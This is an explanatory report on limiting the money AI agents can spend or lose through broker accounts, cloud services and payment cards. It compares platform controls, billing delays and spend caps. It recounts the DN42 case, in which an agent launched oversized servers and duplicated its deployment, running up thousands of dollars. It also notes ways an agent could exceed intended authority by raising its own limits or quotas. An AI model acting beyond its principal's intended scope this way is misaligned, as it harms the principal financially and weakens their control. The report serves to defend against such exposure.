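In 2026 brokers began letting AI agents access customers' accounts. At least 10 retail brokers and trading platforms did so between January and June, according to a Finance Magnates count reported in *Binance Creates Operating System for Agents as AI Trading Moves Beyond APIs* (Chepkova, 2026). Robinhood has reported about 200,000 agent accounts and more than $1.6 billion in trades, according to the comparison site Finder. Customers usually connect an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications use outside services.

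All the firms in that count keep the money an agent can use apart from the customer's other funds. This limits the cash the agent can reach, but whether it also limits how much the customer can lose depends on what the agent may trade. If an account holds $1,000 and can only buy shares for cash, the customer can lose at most $1,000. If the same account can sell futures, the customer may owe more than $1,000 after a price jump, unless the exchange absorbs the excess.

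### Interactive Brokers and Robinhood

Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* describes an "AI Partition" planned for customers of the firm's US, Australian, Irish and Singaporean companies. This is a section of the customer's account in which an agent could trade without confirmation of each order. The customer would fund it with cash, up to a limit, and couldn't move existing positions into it. The agent could trade eligible stocks and equity options, but couldn't borrow or sell short. The firm's standard AI connection is more restrictive, because the agent only drafts trades and the customer submits each one.

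The rule against borrowing and short selling keeps exposure within the cash in the partition. It should also ban selling uncovered calls, because that requires a margin account. Bought options remain a risk, because a cash-funded account avoids an exercise it can't afford only if the broker sells the option or lets it lapse in time.

These protections do not apply if the customer gives an agent ordinary access, for example by letting it operate a web browser that is logged in to the account. Interactive Brokers warns that such an agent has "full control of your account, without any controls or limits". If the account has permission for margin loans and futures, the agent can use them too.

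When Robinhood launched its agentic accounts on May 27, agents could trade only shares (Robinhood 2026). Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* specifies "long" orders, which excludes short sales. Finder reports that Robinhood has since added options and crypto. Agents still can't trade futures or place an order that combines several options. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the balances and order history of all the customer's accounts but can place trades only in the agentic account.

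The ban on combined options orders makes credit spreads harder to use, even though the maximum loss on a spread is known in advance.

It is harder to establish whether a Robinhood agent can borrow. The agentic account is a type of individual investing account, and Robinhood offers both cash and margin investing accounts. Eligible customers with a margin account can switch on borrowing. The most direct evidence is Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, the terms for employees who tested the company's own agent before its release. Its margin section covers testers who open the agentic account as a margin account and warns that they could lose more than they invested. Robinhood therefore planned for at least some agents to trade in margin accounts. The agreement doesn't show whether public customers' agents can do the same, so a customer should check that the account is a cash account, or that borrowing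 is switched off, before relying on the deposit as a limit.

### Futures at Coinbase and Binance

Agents can trade futures at both of these crypto exchanges, but the two set different boundaries.

When Coinbase launched its service for agents in June 2026, an agent could trade crypto and derivatives from either an isolated portfolio or the customer's main balance, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. In its current documentation, Coinbase recommends creating a separate portfolio for the agent and funding it "with only what you're willing to risk". Such a portfolio can hold only spot crypto, which the agent buys outright. To trade US futures, the agent needs access to the default portfolio, so the customer can no longer limit it to separate funds.

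The only remaining controls are two optional spending limits, one on the value of each order and one on the total value of orders in any 24 hours. Coinbase enforces them on its own servers, where neither the agent nor the prompt can change them. If the customer sets neither, the agent's orders have no limit.

Even a strict daily limit restricts only how fast a position can grow. Suppose the limit is $5,000 a day, and Coinbase counts a futures order at the full value of the contracts. An agent that sells $5,000 of futures a day stays within the limit but has a $50,000 position after ten days. If the price then doubles, the customer loses $50,000, and if it triples, $100,000. A daily limit would have to be combined with a limit on the total open position, and even then a sold futures contract has no maximum loss.

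The isolated portfolio has a smaller gap, which is that Coinbase's limits don't apply to transfers between a customer's portfolios. An agent with permission to move funds between two of them could keep refilling the one it trades from. The isolated portfolio caps the agent's losses only if the customer gives the agent access to no other portfolio.

Binance restricts agents to separately funded accounts but lets them trade with leverage. Its Agent OS, launched in August 2026, connects outside agents to a dedicated sub-account. According to Binance, the sub-account starts empty and only the customer can put money into it. The agent can't withdraw funds to an outside address or pull more from the main account. With the customer's permission, it can trade on margin and use several kinds of futures within the sub-account. Binance's own trading assistant, Binance AI Pro, also trades futures and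 margin from a separate sub-account.

Chepkova describes the funded sub-account as the boundary of the agent's discretion. The agent can't spend cash from outside the sub-account, but the customer's losses on its positions are limited to the deposit only if liquidation works or Binance absorbs any excess. A separate permission lets the agent move money between wallets within the sub-account, such as from the spot wallet to a futures wallet. A customer who deposits $10,000 and wants only $1,000 in futures would need to withhold that permission, because otherwise the agent could move the other $9,000 across to support a losing position.

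| Account | What the agent can trade | Separate funding | What limits total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive Brokers, AI Partition | Stocks and equity options, without margin or short sales | Yes | The product rules, if the broker deals with expiring options in time |
| Robinhood, agentic account | Shares, crypto and single options | Yes | The product rules, if the account can't borrow |
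| Coinbase, isolated portfolio | Spot crypto | Yes | The product rule, with access to no other portfolio |
| Coinbase, default portfolio | Spot crypto, shares and futures | No | No firm limit on sold futures |
| Binance, agentic sub-account | Spot crypto, margin and futures | Yes | The deposit, if the exchange absorbs any excess loss |

### Disconnecting an agent

A customer who notices a problem will probably disconnect the agent first, which stops new orders but may leave old ones in place. Interactive Brokers states that revoking access does not automatically cancel pending or partly filled orders. Its agents can place only orders that expire at the end of the trading day, so leftover orders can't do damage for long. The Robinhood test agreement has a similar term. It also lets customers schedule automated tasks as often as once a minute, so several orders could go through before anyone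 reacts.

Existing positions are the larger problem when leverage is involved. A short futures position keeps losing money as the price rises, even if the agent is disconnected, whereas shares bought for cash can be held indefinitely without creating a debt. Binance has an emergency stop that disconnects every agent, cancels open orders and closes positions in a single step. This is useful, but in a crash it closes those positions at whatever price is available.

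Requiring customers to approve each order could catch a dangerous trade earlier. This requirement is on by default for agents that customers set up in Robinhood's app, according to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, but Finder reports that not all customers with outside agents have the option yet. Binance's instructions describe the agent asking before every trade, but the technology site tbreak reports that users can let it run on its own. In Coinbase's own tests, Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation, whereas ChatGPT created the order in one turn.

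### FINRA's warning about authority

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), published before most of these accounts existed, has a page on AI agents. It warns, among other risks, that agents "may act beyond the user's actual or intended scope and authority" and may act without a human checking and approving what they do. It suggests that brokers consider where to require human oversight and how to restrict what an agent can do. In a later post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Greg Ruppert repeated the warning and listed trade execution agents among the types that brokers have begun to explore.

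The warning is more about brokers' own use of agents than their customers' use, and it sets no limit on leverage or exposure. Ruppert's post says that it creates no new legal requirements, though existing rules still apply. Finder reports that in June 2026 a group of House Democrats asked the Securities and Exchange Commission how it oversees trading by AI agents.

FINRA's distinction between actual and intended authority matters when a customer connects an agent to a trading account. Suppose the customer tells the agent to buy only ether but lets it place orders in a Coinbase portfolio that can hold futures. The agent's actual authority is then wider than the customer intended. If it sells a futures contract, Coinbase has no reason to reject the order, and its terms make the customer solely responsible for reviewing and authorizing the agent's trades. Coinbase gives the same warning about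 research budgets: "an instruction to the agent is not a server-enforced session spending limit". The customer can avoid the problem by giving the agent access only to a portfolio that can't hold futures.

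## Cloud services billed after use

Cloud providers rent out computers by the second and usually send the bill afterwards. An agent with access to a cloud account can therefore run up a debt without borrowing from a broker. It can start a server without paying anything upfront, and the principal owes a little more for every second until someone turns the server off.

### From the API call to the card

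To start a server on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud provider, an agent sends a RunInstances request through its programming interface (API). AWS checks whether the agent's credentials allow the request and whether the account is within its quota, the limit on how much of a resource it can run at once. AWS doesn't check whether the principal could afford to run the server for a month.

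If the request passes, the server starts within a minute or two, and AWS begins recording how long it runs, how much storage it uses and how much data it sends out. AWS later multiplies these quantities by their prices and posts the result to Cost Explorer, where customers look up their costs. AWS normally charges the customer's card once a month, but it can do so earlier.

According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, a launch request appears within minutes in CloudTrail, AWS's log of API calls, but its cost reaches the billing data about a day later. AWS's *Detecting unusual spend with Amazon Cost Anomaly Detection* gives the delay in Cost Explorer as up to 24 hours. During this delay, the charge already counts among the "bills incurred but unpaid" in the exposure formula, but it appears in neither the agent's balance nor the principal's cost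 report.

### Why a budget alert is not a cap

AWS customers can set a budget of, say, $500 a month and receive an email when their costs pass it. According to AWS's cost management blog, these alerts go out after spending has exceeded the threshold, and waiting for a person to respond adds further delay. Customers can also set the budget to trigger an automatic action, such as withdrawing permissions or stopping servers, which removes the wait for a person but still depends on delayed billing data.

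The amount by which spending can pass the budget has a simple upper bound:

overshoot ≤ peak hourly spend × (billing delay + time to shut down)

Suppose an agent's spending passes a $500 limit at noon. The agent can keep spending, up to its peak hourly rate, until the overspending appears in the billing data and the servers shut down. If the peak rate is $20 an hour, the data are 24 hours late and shutdown takes an hour, the overshoot is at most $500, and the bill could reach $1,000. At $200 an hour, the overshoot could be $5,000.

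The budget does not appear on the right-hand side, so lowering it from $500 to $50 makes the alert arrive earlier, but the overshoot can be as large as before. Only a lower peak rate or a faster response reduces the overshoot.

The bound holds only if the principal doesn't underestimate its terms. The billing delay has to include the wait between checks. For example, AWS's anomaly detection, which looks for unusual spending, runs about three times a day. The shutdown time has to include the hours before anyone reads the email. The peak rate has to be the most the agent *could* spend in an hour, which may be far more than it has ever spent in one. The shutdown also has to stop the spending. An action that only forbids new launches leaves existing servers running, and an agent that keeps its permissions can replace the servers it has lost.

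### The DN42 scan

DN42 is a private network on which hobbyists practise the techniques used in the internet's backbone. On May 9, 2026, an AI agent asked DN42's administrators for help joining. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) is a network engineer's first-hand account of the next few days.

The agent said that its user wanted an index of the network and had set a deadline for the following week, when the agent's AWS key would expire. It also said that its instructions forbade it to write code in git repositories, where programmers keep their work. No similar restriction applied on AWS, where its key let it start anything.

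To scan the network, the agent chose five servers with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and other AWS services. InfoQ reports that the target was 20 gigabits per second, with spare capacity in case of failure, although most DN42 members run their nodes on small rented servers. The agent then repeatedly reapplied its deployment template, creating duplicates of the whole installation. The community estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

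The operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and received a bill for $6,531.30, which AWS later cut to $1,894.

The agent spent an average of about $272 an hour. At that rate, it would have passed a $500 budget in less than two hours. With billing data 24 hours behind, the alert would have arrived almost 26 hours after the agent started, when the bill would have been about $7,000. The operator had turned the agent off by then, so the alert would not have reduced the bill.

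The rate probably rose with each duplicate, so its peak would have been above $272. At AWS's US list prices, five servers of that type cost roughly $11 an hour, or about $260 a day. The oversized servers therefore explain only a small part of the bill, and the rest must have come from the duplicates, the other services and data charges. Other people may have caused some of the data charges. Lan Tian also describes attempts to "gaslight" the agent and to waste its outgoing traffic, which AWS bills by the gigabyte.

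According to Lan Tian's chat logs, the operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might well have chosen smaller servers, but the same key would have let it make other expensive mistakes.

### Stolen keys, missing alerts and wrong bills

The DN42 bill came from an agent's own decisions. Other large cloud bills in 2026 had different causes, and some of the controls that would have prevented them also differ.

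InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was then charged $14,000 for a single day. Attackers had taken access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude models on Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers AI models from several companies. The agency had built a chatbot with one of the cheaper Claude models and expected to pay less than $100. But its keys gave access to all of Bedrock, and AWS had made every model available by default in 2025.

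The thieves spent about $583 an hour, more than twice the DN42 agent's average. The keys let them run the models directly without setting up servers, so the rule against large servers that would have stopped the DN42 agent would not have stopped them. A rule that allowed only the chatbot's own model would have limited them to a cheaper one, and using temporary credentials instead of permanent keys would have made the theft less useful. Neither measure helps much against an agent that misuses access it is supposed to have. The agency received the bill although no one there had run the models, so for the principal, a stolen key creates exposure just as an agent's mistake does.

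In another case, the customer had an alert, but it did not cover the spending. Speed (2026), in *Bedrock and a hard place*, reports on a reader of The Register who tried Claude Opus through Bedrock and owed $30,141.33 for April. The reader had set up anomaly detection a month before first using Bedrock, with an alert for increases of at least $100 and 40 percent. But AWS billed Claude through its Marketplace, a shop for other companies' products, which anomaly detection did not monitor. Promotional credits paid the first $8,026.54, so nothing looked wrong for weeks. AWS sent no notice when the credits ran out and it began to invoice the customer, so the first warning was the invoice itself.

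If no monitor covers the spending, the billing delay in the bound lasts until the invoice arrives, which can take a month. AWS pointed out to The Register that a different tool, AWS Budgets, did cover these charges. On August 19, AWS (2026) extended anomaly detection to Claude and other outside models on Bedrock.

Even good billing data don't limit spending if no one acts on them. Amazon spent $1.8 million on a project that used Claude to match author records with product listings, according to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*, which follows a Financial Times report. The project overshot its budget by 860 percent, which implies a budget of about $190,000. Amazon did not notice for five months, and the matching failed. Tom's Hardware adds two smaller overruns from the same internal figures: $541,000 on a financial auditing tool and $134,000 on a system to speed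 up deliveries. Amazon replied that it was experimenting and learning how to use the technology cost-efficiently. A day's delay in the billing data can't explain five months, so for nearly all of that time the figures were available but no one had looked at them or understood them.

The bill can also be wrong. In beSharp's *Your AWS Bill Is Not an Observability Tool*, an engineer recounts testing autonomous agents on Bedrock in February 2026 and receiving a $58,000 bill for work that should have cost about $50. AWS's metering had overcounted by a factor of about a thousand. The engineer could prove this because the application had kept its own count of tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for), and AWS corrected the bill within days. A principal that relies only on the provider's meter can't tell whether a large bill comes from such an error or from a runaway agent.

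### Controls in the order in which they act

KodeKloud, which trains cloud engineers, warns on its blog that most failed attempts at cost control "mistake a notification for a limit". Sorting the controls by when they act shows the difference.

| Control | When it acts | What the agent can still spend |
|---|---|---|
| Permission rules and quotas | Before a server starts or a request runs | Whatever they allow, for as long as it runs |
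| Alerts on launches | Within minutes | Whatever it spends before someone responds |
| Budget alerts and actions | After cost data arrive, up to a day later | Its peak hourly spend times the whole delay |
| Prepaid credit | When the credit reaches zero | The credit, plus any requests still running |
| Prepaid credit with automatic top-up | Only at a limit on the top-ups, if there is one | As much as the card will pay |

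**Permission rules and quotas.** Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends blocking expensive server types in any account an agent uses. The account also needs a limit on the number of servers, because a thousand small servers can cost as much as a few large ones. AWS sets its server quotas in virtual processors, and a quota of 32 would have blocked even one of the DN42 servers.

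A principal who limits both the price and the number of servers can calculate in advance the most an agent can spend on them. If the agent can run at most 20 servers, each costing $0.05 an hour, it can spend at most $1 an hour on servers, or about $730 a month. Storage and outgoing data cost extra. This limit holds only if the agent doesn't have permission to request a higher quota, which it could otherwise do through the same API.

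For AI models, quotas cap the number of requests or tokens per minute. KodeKloud notes that they act immediately but don't cap the monthly total. They do limit peak hourly spend, which makes it possible to calculate the maximum overshoot of the budget.

**Alerts on launches.** CloudTrail can raise an alert when an agent starts a large server, before the server's price reaches the billing data the next day. If someone had seen such an alert and stopped the DN42 agent after half an hour, the bill would have been about $136 at the average rate. If the alert had arrived at night and the operator had slept for eight hours, the bill would have been nearly $2,200. An automatic response avoids that delay, but it can also shut down legitimate work.

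A principal can shorten the billing delay by calculating costs itself. *How to Enforce Per-User Spending Limits on Amazon Bedrock*, a guide on AWS's support forum re:Post, describes a system that adds up each user's spending and withdraws access at a monthly limit. The system runs about an hour behind and costs around $3.50 a month if it uses detailed billing reports, or runs almost in real time for about $15.50 a month if it uses Bedrock's log of requests. With a one-hour delay instead of a 24-hour one, the thieves who spent $583 an hour could have exceeded a limit by about $600 rather than about $14,000.

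### Prepaid credit and automatic top-up

Some services charge in advance. The customer buys, say, $50 of credit, each request uses some of it, and requests fail once it is gone. OpenAI and Anthropic have both sold access to their models this way. Giving an agent prepaid credit is close to giving it cash, since the principal's exposure is roughly the amount loaded, though it can be slightly more if the provider lets unfinished requests complete.

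Automatic top-up removes this stop. Suppose the account adds $50 from the principal's card whenever the credit falls below $10. An agent spending $272 an hour would trigger a top-up every 11 minutes, or about 130 a day, totaling around $6,500. Anyone who checked the credit that day would have seen a reassuring $10 to $60. The principal can restore the cap by limiting how much top-ups can add each month, as long as the agent can't change that limit.

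When The Register's reader ran out of promotional credit, AWS kept the service running and started charging for it.

### Which hard caps exist

A hard cap stops the service when spending reaches a limit. In *We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, the software developer Willison (2026) argues that every service with usage-based billing should have one by default. Customers who want no cap would tick a box accepting responsibility for the charges. Willison reasons that coding agents make it easy to start things that cost money, and that a customer who is asleep won't see a warning email sent at midnight.

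The main objection to a spending cap is that it can take a company's website offline just when it is busiest. Willison expects most businesses to prefer errors from a capped service to a surprise bill of $10,000. That seems right for an agent's experiments, but less so for an online shop that might lose more than $10,000 by closing for a day. Giving agents their own accounts, as InfoQ recommends, largely resolves this conflict because a cap on an agent's account leaves the shop running.

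Large providers long offered only alerts for most services, but they began to add hard caps in 2026:

| Cap | What it covers | Availability | At the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS project spend limit | One project's monthly costs | A limited number of customers | AWS pauses the project |
| Amazon Bedrock Gateway | AI model use, by user or group | Announced December 1, 2026 | Administrators can block further use |
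| Google Cloud spend caps | Four services, by project | General since November 2026 | Google pauses new usage |
| Microsoft Foundry cost controls | AI projects, models and agents | Preview since November 2026 | Foundry alerts or blocks new requests |
| Cloudflare AI Gateway | Model requests sent through the gateway | Available | Cloudflare rejects requests |

AWS's project spend limit comes closest to what Willison asks for, although customers still have to switch it on. AWS describes the limit in its instructions as a ceiling on a project's costs before tax. When a project reaches it, AWS stops everything in the project. The instructions also mention "usage that was not charged" in a paused project, which suggests that AWS covers the cost of any usage past the limit. If so, customers no longer pay for the extra usage that builds up during the billing delay.

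The limit must be at least $20 or AWS's estimate of the project's likely spending, whichever is greater. The estimate rises with the number of resources already running, so the principal should set the limit before the agent starts work. Optional early measures block new launches about seven days before the project would reach its limit, pause idle resources about five days before, and pause the most expensive ones about four days before. These measures suit costs that rise slowly. An agent spending $272 an hour, starting from zero, would reach a $500 limit in under two hours, which is too soon for the measures to take effect in stages.

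A cap can itself cause damage. Under the early measures, AWS pauses a costly server by terminating it and keeping a copy of its disks. For some AI models, it deletes the reserved capacity and the weights of any model the customer has fine-tuned on it, so the customer has to train that model again. If nobody acts within 90 days after a project is paused, AWS permanently deletes its data.

Only a project's owners can change its spend limit, but AWS applies any change, including an increase, immediately. An agent with owner's rights could therefore raise the limit and keep spending.

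*AWS eyes AI cost savings with new cost controls* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Bedrock Gateway lets administrators set dollar limits on AI model spending for each user and group, and block spending when they reach those limits. *Amazon Bedrock新增成本控制与智能路由功能*, a Chinese press release from AWS, adds that the gateway enforces budgets before a request reaches the model. Because the gateway covers only AI models, it would not have stopped the DN42 agent, which spent its money on servers. Another new AWS product, DevOps Agent, bills by the second and has "no built-in spending cap or alert mechanism", an AWS support engineer warns in AWS re:Post's *Articles tagged with AWS CloudFormation*.

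**Google Cloud and Azure.** Google's spend caps pause new usage of a service without deleting anything. They cover the Gemini API, Google's platform for agents, and two services that run customers' code on demand, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Spend Caps Reach General Availability with API and Monthly Resets* (2026). They don't cover ordinary virtual servers, so an agent that repeated the DN42 deployment at Google would not hit a cap. Google also bills customers for any spending before the cap takes effect, so the overshoot bound still applies. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, the Foundry platform for AI applications can block requests from a project, a model or a single agent. It counts usage as requests run instead of waiting for the invoice, according to Microsoft's *Cost controls overview (preview)* (2026). Like Google's caps, these controls don't cover the whole cloud account; they limit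 only AI use.

Customers who buy directly from a model's developer can often get tighter spending limits than those who go through a cloud provider. The cloud economist Corey Quinn told The Register that he does most of his Claude work directly with Anthropic because it offers real-time billing, cutoffs and a separate limit for each API key. He said these controls had already saved him from some potentially expensive mistakes.

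### Requests that run at the same time

Spending can exceed even a cap that uses live data. Cloudflare's AI Gateway passes requests from a customer's software to model providers. It keeps a running total of their cost and checks whether the total has reached the limit before forwarding each request. But it adds a request's cost only once the request is complete, because the price depends on the length of the model's answer. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* therefore warns that "a burst of concurrent requests can briefly exceed the limit".

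Suppose the limit is $100, the total is $99, and an agent sends 500 requests at once that each cost $0.50. Cloudflare checks each request against the $99 total and forwards them all, which raises the total to $349. In general, the overshoot is at most the number of requests running at once multiplied by the highest cost of one request. That is a few cents or dollars for a single agent that waits for each answer, but it can be more than the limit for a program that runs hundreds of agents in parallel.

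A principal can restrict the burst by limiting requests per minute and the length of answers. The service rules out overspending completely only if it sets aside the highest possible cost of each request before starting it. Amazon Braket, which rents out quantum computers, has a spending cap that checks each task before creating it and rejects any that would exceed the remaining budget, according to AWS's *Amazon Braket introduces spending limits feature for quantum processing units* (2025).

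Cloudflare can also give each agent its own budget, based on an identifier that the customer's software attaches to each request. Every new identifier gets a new budget, so the agent must not be able to choose its own identifier. Cloudflare estimates spending from token counts and list prices, so the provider's bill may differ. A customer can also have requests sent to a cheaper model once the main model's limit is reached. The agent then keeps spending, so the principal needs a separate limit on total spending across all models.

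### Three-year commitments bought by API call

Unlike in the earlier cases, the debt from an AWS savings plan keeps growing even after the customer turns everything off. The plan gives a discount to customers who promise to spend a minimum amount per hour for one or three years. With the "no upfront" option, the customer pays nothing at purchase and AWS bills the commitment monthly.

An agent with the right permission can buy such a plan with a single API call. If it commits to $10 an hour for three years, the total is

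10 × 24 × 365 × 3 = $262,800

The agent's balance doesn't change that day. The first full month costs about $7,300, so an agent with $10,000 would run out of money during the second month and leave the principal with almost three years of payments.

AWS charges the $10 whether or not the customer uses any servers in that hour, and an unused hour doesn't carry over to the next. The charge continues even if the principal notices a problem and deletes every server in the account, so the time to shut down in the overshoot bound is now three years. Alerts on daily spending may not help either, since the plan costs $240 a day and wouldn't set off an alert at $500. If the agent bought the plan to replace servers that had cost $15 an hour, the daily bill would fall.

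An agent could have a good reason to buy a savings plan, such as an instruction from its principal to reduce the cloud bill. The plan will do that if the company really needs the computing power for three years, but the agent may know little about the company's future needs. Commitments of this length are also becoming more common. *Cloud cost management gets insurance backing in the AI era* (Stevens, 2026) reports that Aran Khanna of the cloud cost company Archera said in December that AI is forcing customers into multiyear commitments for GPUs, the chips that run AI models.

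Since March 2024, AWS has let customers return a savings plan within seven days of buying it, provided that the commitment is no more than $100 an hour, the return falls in the same calendar month as the purchase, and they haven't used up their allowance of returns. A customer who buys a plan on January 10 can return it until January 17, but one who buys on January 30 has only until the end of January 31. Customers can't cancel a plan after the return period ends. They can't return a plan of $101 an hour at all, though it adds up to more than $2.65 million over three years.

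Until the window closes, the principal can cancel the $262,800 commitment free of charge, as with the shop agent's shelving order. A monthly invoice may arrive too late for that, but an alert on the API call would reach the principal within minutes. An even safer option is to deny the agent permission to buy savings plans and reserved capacity, and have a person make those purchases.

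## Cards, subscriptions and charges that come after approval

An agent that isn't allowed to buy a three-year savings plan may still have a card number, which is enough to start a free trial. The agent pays nothing that day, but the principal will owe a fee unless someone cancels in time. Even with an ordinary card purchase, the merchant can sometimes collect more than the card's issuer approved.

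### The stages of a card payment

A card payment begins with an authorization, a request from the merchant to the issuer (the company that provided the card) to approve an amount. The request travels through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. Stripe, a payments company, lets businesses issue cards, including cards for AI agents. According to its *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe first checks that the account has enough money, that the card is active and that the business's spending controls allow the purchase. The business can also have its own software review each request, but the software must answer within two seconds. After approval, Stripe deducts the amount from the available balance and holds it for the merchant.

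The merchant may later ask the card issuer to approve a larger amount. A hotel might get approval for $100 at check-in and then request another $20 for room service. The issuer can refuse the $20, but the guest has already eaten and still owes it to the hotel.

The merchant then captures the payment by submitting the final amount. The network passes this amount to the issuer (clearing), and the money moves from the issuer to the merchant's bank (settlement). Capture normally happens within 24 hours, according to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies have up to 31 days. If Stripe approved the authorization, the capture always succeeds, regardless of the spending controls or whether the card is still active. An agent could book a hotel room on December 1 with a card that its principal deletes on December 2, and the hotel could still collect the money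 on January 1.

A hold can also expire before the merchant collects. Stripe then returns the amount to the available balance, but the merchant can still capture it late. Suppose an agent has $1,000, of which $600 is on hold for a hotel. When the hold expires, the available balance is $1,000 again. If the agent then spends $900 and the hotel captures its $600, the charges total $1,500.

### How much a merchant can add

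Card networks let some merchants capture more than the authorized amount without asking again, which is how a restaurant collects a tip. The issuer has to honor these "overcaptures" up to a maximum. Airwallex's *Handle Overcaptures*, a guide from another company that issues cards, lists the maximums:

| Purchase | Most the merchant can add |
|---|---|
| Taxis, restaurants, bars, hairdressers and spas | 20% |
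| Hotels and cruises | 15% |
| Car rental | 15% or $75, whichever is greater |
| Other purchases made without the physical card, such as online | 15% |

Agents mostly buy online, so the last row matters most to them. If an agent's card has a limit of $100 per payment, an online shop can get approval for $100 and then collect $115, and a car rental company can collect $175 after the same approval. Airwallex warns that collecting more than the approved amount, called overcapture, can push the customer's balance below zero.

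A fuel pump requests card approval before the final price is known. It requests $1, and Stripe by default holds $100, which it later replaces with the actual price.

If a merchant collects more than it should, the principal can dispute the difference. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* gives the example of a merchant that gets approval for $75 and collects $92. The principal has 110 days after the charge clears to dispute the extra $17, but the cash has already left the balance.

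### What a virtual card's limit guarantees

A virtual card is a card number without a plastic card. A principal can create one for each agent or each purchase, and limit how much can be charged to it per payment, per day or per month. By default, Stripe limits a new card without a limit of its own to $500 a day, and any single authorization to $10,000, according to its *Issuing spending controls*.

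These limits keep spending close to the intended amount but aren't exact. Tips and fees added after approval can push spending over them. Stripe's running total can also be up to 30 seconds behind, so an agent that places several orders at once could exceed a daily limit, much as a burst of requests can exceed Cloudflare's. Daily limits reset at midnight UTC, so an agent with a $500 limit could spend $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after.

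A spending limit on one category of merchant doesn't restrict spending in the others. An agent with a $40 weekly limit on fast food, and no other limit except Stripe's defaults, could still spend hundreds of dollars on electronics. The principal would have to block the other categories separately.

More seriously, the limits apply only to the amount the merchant requests at the time. To start a free trial, a merchant may send a card verification, a $0 request to check that the card works. Stripe approves these by default if they pass basic security checks, so a card with a $1 limit can be enough to sign up for a plan at any price.

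### From a free trial to $1,188

Suppose that on January 1 an agent starts a 14-day free trial of some design software. Under the terms, the trial becomes a twelve-month plan at $99 a month unless the customer cancels by January 14. The agent pays $0 that day. If no one cancels, the principal owes

12 × 99 = $1,188

| Date | Paid so far | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| January 1: the trial starts | $0 | $0, because the principal can cancel free of charge |
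| January 15: the plan starts | $99 | $1,188 |
| June 15: sixth payment | $594 | $1,188 |
| January 15 of the next year: the plan renews | $1,287 | $2,376 |

A limit of $100 per payment allows every one of these charges. A limit of $100 a month covers only one such plan, but it doesn't stop the agent from starting twelve trials at $0 each. If all twelve become paid plans, the principal owes $14,256 over the year, and the card will pay only $1,188 of it.

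A plan that the customer can cancel at the end of any month is much less risky, even at the same price, because the principal never owes more than the current month's $99. But the two plans look identical on a card statement, so a principal can tell them apart only by reading the terms.

Some annual plans let the customer leave early for a fee. If the plan is $99 a month and the fee is half of the remaining payments, a customer who leaves after three months pays $297 for those months plus a $445.50 fee, or $742.50 in total. In 2024 the US government sued Adobe over a fee of this kind, alleging that the company had hidden it from customers.

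### Deleted cards, replacement numbers and collections

A principal who discovers the design software plan in late March might delete the agent's card. The April payment then fails, but the remaining $891 is still due because deleting the card doesn't cancel the contract.

Replacing the card may not stop the payments. Visa and Mastercard both run "account updater" services. When an issuer replaces a lost or expired card, it can report the new number to the network, which passes it on to merchants that have stored the old one. Those merchants can then charge the new card for an agent's forgotten subscriptions. If the issuer reports the account as closed, merchants get no new number, so closing a card works better than replacing it. Letting the card expire may not stop the payments either, since Stripe permits recurring charges on expired cards until the principal cancels the card or deactivates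 the cardholder.

After a failed payment, the merchant will usually try the card again and send reminders. Many merchants then end the service and write off the debt if it is small. Others pass it to a collection agency, which typically keeps a share of what it recovers. They may also sell the debt at a discount to a company that keeps whatever it collects. Collectors can demand payment and may report the debt to credit bureaus. If the creditor sues and wins, it can take money from the principal's bank account or, in many states, from wages.

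If a consumer disputes a debt within 30 days of a collector's notice, US law requires the collector to pause collection until it has sent verification. This rule doesn't cover business debts, and it doesn't help if the notices go to an email address that the agent entered at sign-up and that no person reads.

### US rules on automatic renewal

A trial that becomes a paid plan is one type of "negative option", an offer in which the seller treats the customer's silence as consent to pay. In October 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule that would have made sellers let customers cancel as easily as they had signed up. A federal appeals court struck down the rule on July 8, 2025, six days before the compliance date (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining negative option billing*). The FTC had skipped a preliminary economic analysis that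 the law requires for rules with a large impact. The court objected only to the procedure, so the FTC could try again.

In February 2026 the FTC formally restored the rule's earlier version, according to Subscription Insider's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Click-to-Cancel Vacatur*. That 1973 version covers only plans like book clubs, which send each new item unless the member declines it. The FTC's *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026) cites a staff estimate that only 25 sellers were subject to it. In the same notice, published in March, the FTC asked for comments on whether to write a new rule.

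The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 still applies to online free trials. It requires sellers to clearly disclose all material terms before taking the customer's billing details, obtain express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

The FTC has continued to enforce this law. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that the agency sued JustAnswer, a question-and-answer service, in January 2026. According to the complaint, JustAnswer advertised access for $1 to $5 and then charged up to $125 a month. Another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, lists settlements with Amazon over Prime subscriptions ($2.5 billion), Match ($14 million) and Chegg ($7.5 million).

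State and local rules add to the federal ones. Roughly 30 states have their own legislation, according to Jones Day's *FTC Revives Click-to-Cancel Rule* (2026). New York City has required cancellation to be as easy as sign-up since October 1, 2026 (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*, 2026).

According to Rijo, Visa also requires merchants to send cardholders a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge after a free trial, while Mastercard sets a window of three to seven days. This message may be the principal's best chance to notice an agent's trial before it leads to a charge, so it should go to a mailbox that a person reads.

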